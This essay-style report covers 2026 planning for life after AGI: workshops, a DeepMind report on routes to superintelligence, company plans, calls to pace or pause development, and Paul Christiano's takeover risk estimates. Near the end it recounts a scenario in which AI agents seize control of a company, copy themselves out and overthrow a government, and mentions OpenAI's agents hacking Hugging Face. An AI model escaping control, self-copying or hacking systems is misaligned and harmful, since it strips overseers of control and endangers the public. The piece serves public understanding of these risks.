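Researchers and companies kept planning for life after AGI as these forecasts changed. On 26 April, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, hosted the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) in Rio de Janeiro, with contributions from 13 teams. None of the workshop's six organisers had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the subject had spread beyond the group that ran the 2025 workshops. Conference workshops take months to arrange, so the organisers probably started on this one while forecasts were still lengthening.

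The third workshop in the original series took place in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers' announcement, asked how political systems could adapt once they no longer need humans, what it would mean for AI systems to act independently in the economy, and where values will come from when humans aren't the only source of ideas. The organisers called the whole question "increasingly pressing", whereas for the San Diego workshop they had assumed only that AI would "eventually" be transformative.

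The advertised talks included Samuel Hammond on "Post-AGI Statecraft", Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery" and Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future". Seb Krier's title, "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", refers to the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people can settle conflicts privately if the cost of bargaining is low enough. David Krueger was to discuss "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", so slowing down was on the post-AGI agenda six months before the November forecasts.

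Google DeepMind researchers published, and later revised, a long report on what follows AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes to superintelligence (ASI): more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. The researchers say their analysis doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

The report's most useful idea for society is "cognitive industrialization". Each year, better hardware cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by a factor of about 1.5, and better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of about three. Genewein and colleagues round the combined saving down to fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if AI never became more capable, most people could eventually afford work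 that only the richest companies can buy now. Jobs, education and politics would all change. Tasks that still needed humans would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

They expect a series of upheavals rather than one big change when AGI arrives, so governments would probably have to adjust their taxes and schools more than once. They make the fairly modest suggestion of tracking how far AI has automated AI research, much as METR went on to do.

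The companies' leaders published plans too. Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Jakub Pachocki called theirs "Built to benefit everyone", which echoes Altman's hope in 2025 of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Demis Hassabis wrote "A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age". According to Wiblin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis all wanted the world to be able to pause the most dangerous research together, in case evidence showed that a pause was necessary. By contrast, Altman wrote in a June 2025 essay that he expected the takeoff to feel manageable.

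The AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", along with a proposal for regulating AI in the United States. The group's proposals for society are mainly political. It wants an international agreement on AI development, and by November it wanted an industry-wide pause to come first. The group gave the rush to publish this plan as one reason for the delay to its August forecasts.

It is less clear that planning increased when forecasts shortened. The Berkeley workshop was a sequel, Google DeepMind had been hiring for post-AGI research since 2025, and the Rio workshop was probably under way before the forecasts changed. But much of the planning had turned to controlling the speed of AI development, and little of that work dealt with incomes or elections.

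### Pacing, pausing and takeover

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. More than 1,350 of them signed it, by Wiblin's count. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can all support building the means to do so. Wiblin had declined to sign a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in July he thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the downsides.

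On 12 September Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani report that he wanted safety measures to catch up, but that President Trump's administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. When Amodei made the appeal, METR's staff were at Anthropic collecting the data that would show the company moving twice as fast as before. A slowdown could, for example, require a company to wait 90 days before using each much stronger model to help build the next. If the company produced two such models a year, the waits would take up about half its time, which might roughly cancel the acceleration METR had measured.

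Christiano gave the starkest warning. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. On 9 November, in Toronto, he opened the first of three public lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, which people could no more stop than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thought the risk was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

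A week later, in his interview with Patel, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and put the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) retells the scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the government.

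Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, mainly because their security was poor. If a company built something dangerous and then tried to slow down, a rival country could steal the methods and carry on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thought fixing the security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12 months, and that he admitted his view wasn't widely held. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that the pause was meant to give alignment work time to catch up.

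Christiano cited METR's report and the wave of mathematical results among his reasons. His first lecture and the AI Futures Project's new forecast were both responses to the same evidence about what AI could already do. The lecture came a day before the forecast, so the forecast can't have prompted it.

### Which dangers a 2027 date makes urgent

Christiano's 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if spread evenly. In the hypothetical example comparing a yearly risk of takeover with a slow loss of human influence, a risk that high left a 15-year loss of influence almost no chance of finishing before a takeover. Anyone who accepts his estimate would therefore expect takeover to come first.

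The early date is only part of the reason. The November forecasts also imply a fast takeoff, in which AI goes in perhaps a year from speeding up human researchers to outdoing top experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues add that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. AGI in 2027 followed by ten years of slow improvement would leave far more room for structural harms. People heard about the early date, the fast takeoff and the unready safety research together in November, so their reaction can't show which mattered most.

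It also isn't evidence that many people changed their minds about the threats. Kokotajlo and Christiano had worked on AI takeover for years. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an incident like that makes a takeover easier to picture regardless of one's timelines. No new survey compared how people with different timelines ranked the dangers.

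Structural explanations also persisted. In Christiano's account, AI systems seize control, but companies and countries let it happen because they are racing and can steal from each other. Like Amodei, he proposes changing how companies behave, the kind of remedy that people who worry about structural harms usually favour.

A successful pause would make the structural dangers more pressing again. It would hold back the systems most likely to seize control, but companies could keep replacing workers with the AI they already had. Even if all work on algorithms stopped, hardware improvements at the rate Genewein and colleagues use would make today's AI nearly 60 times cheaper to run within ten years. Governments would be losing taxes on wages throughout. In November, Mowshowitz warned equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if superintelligence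 takes longer.
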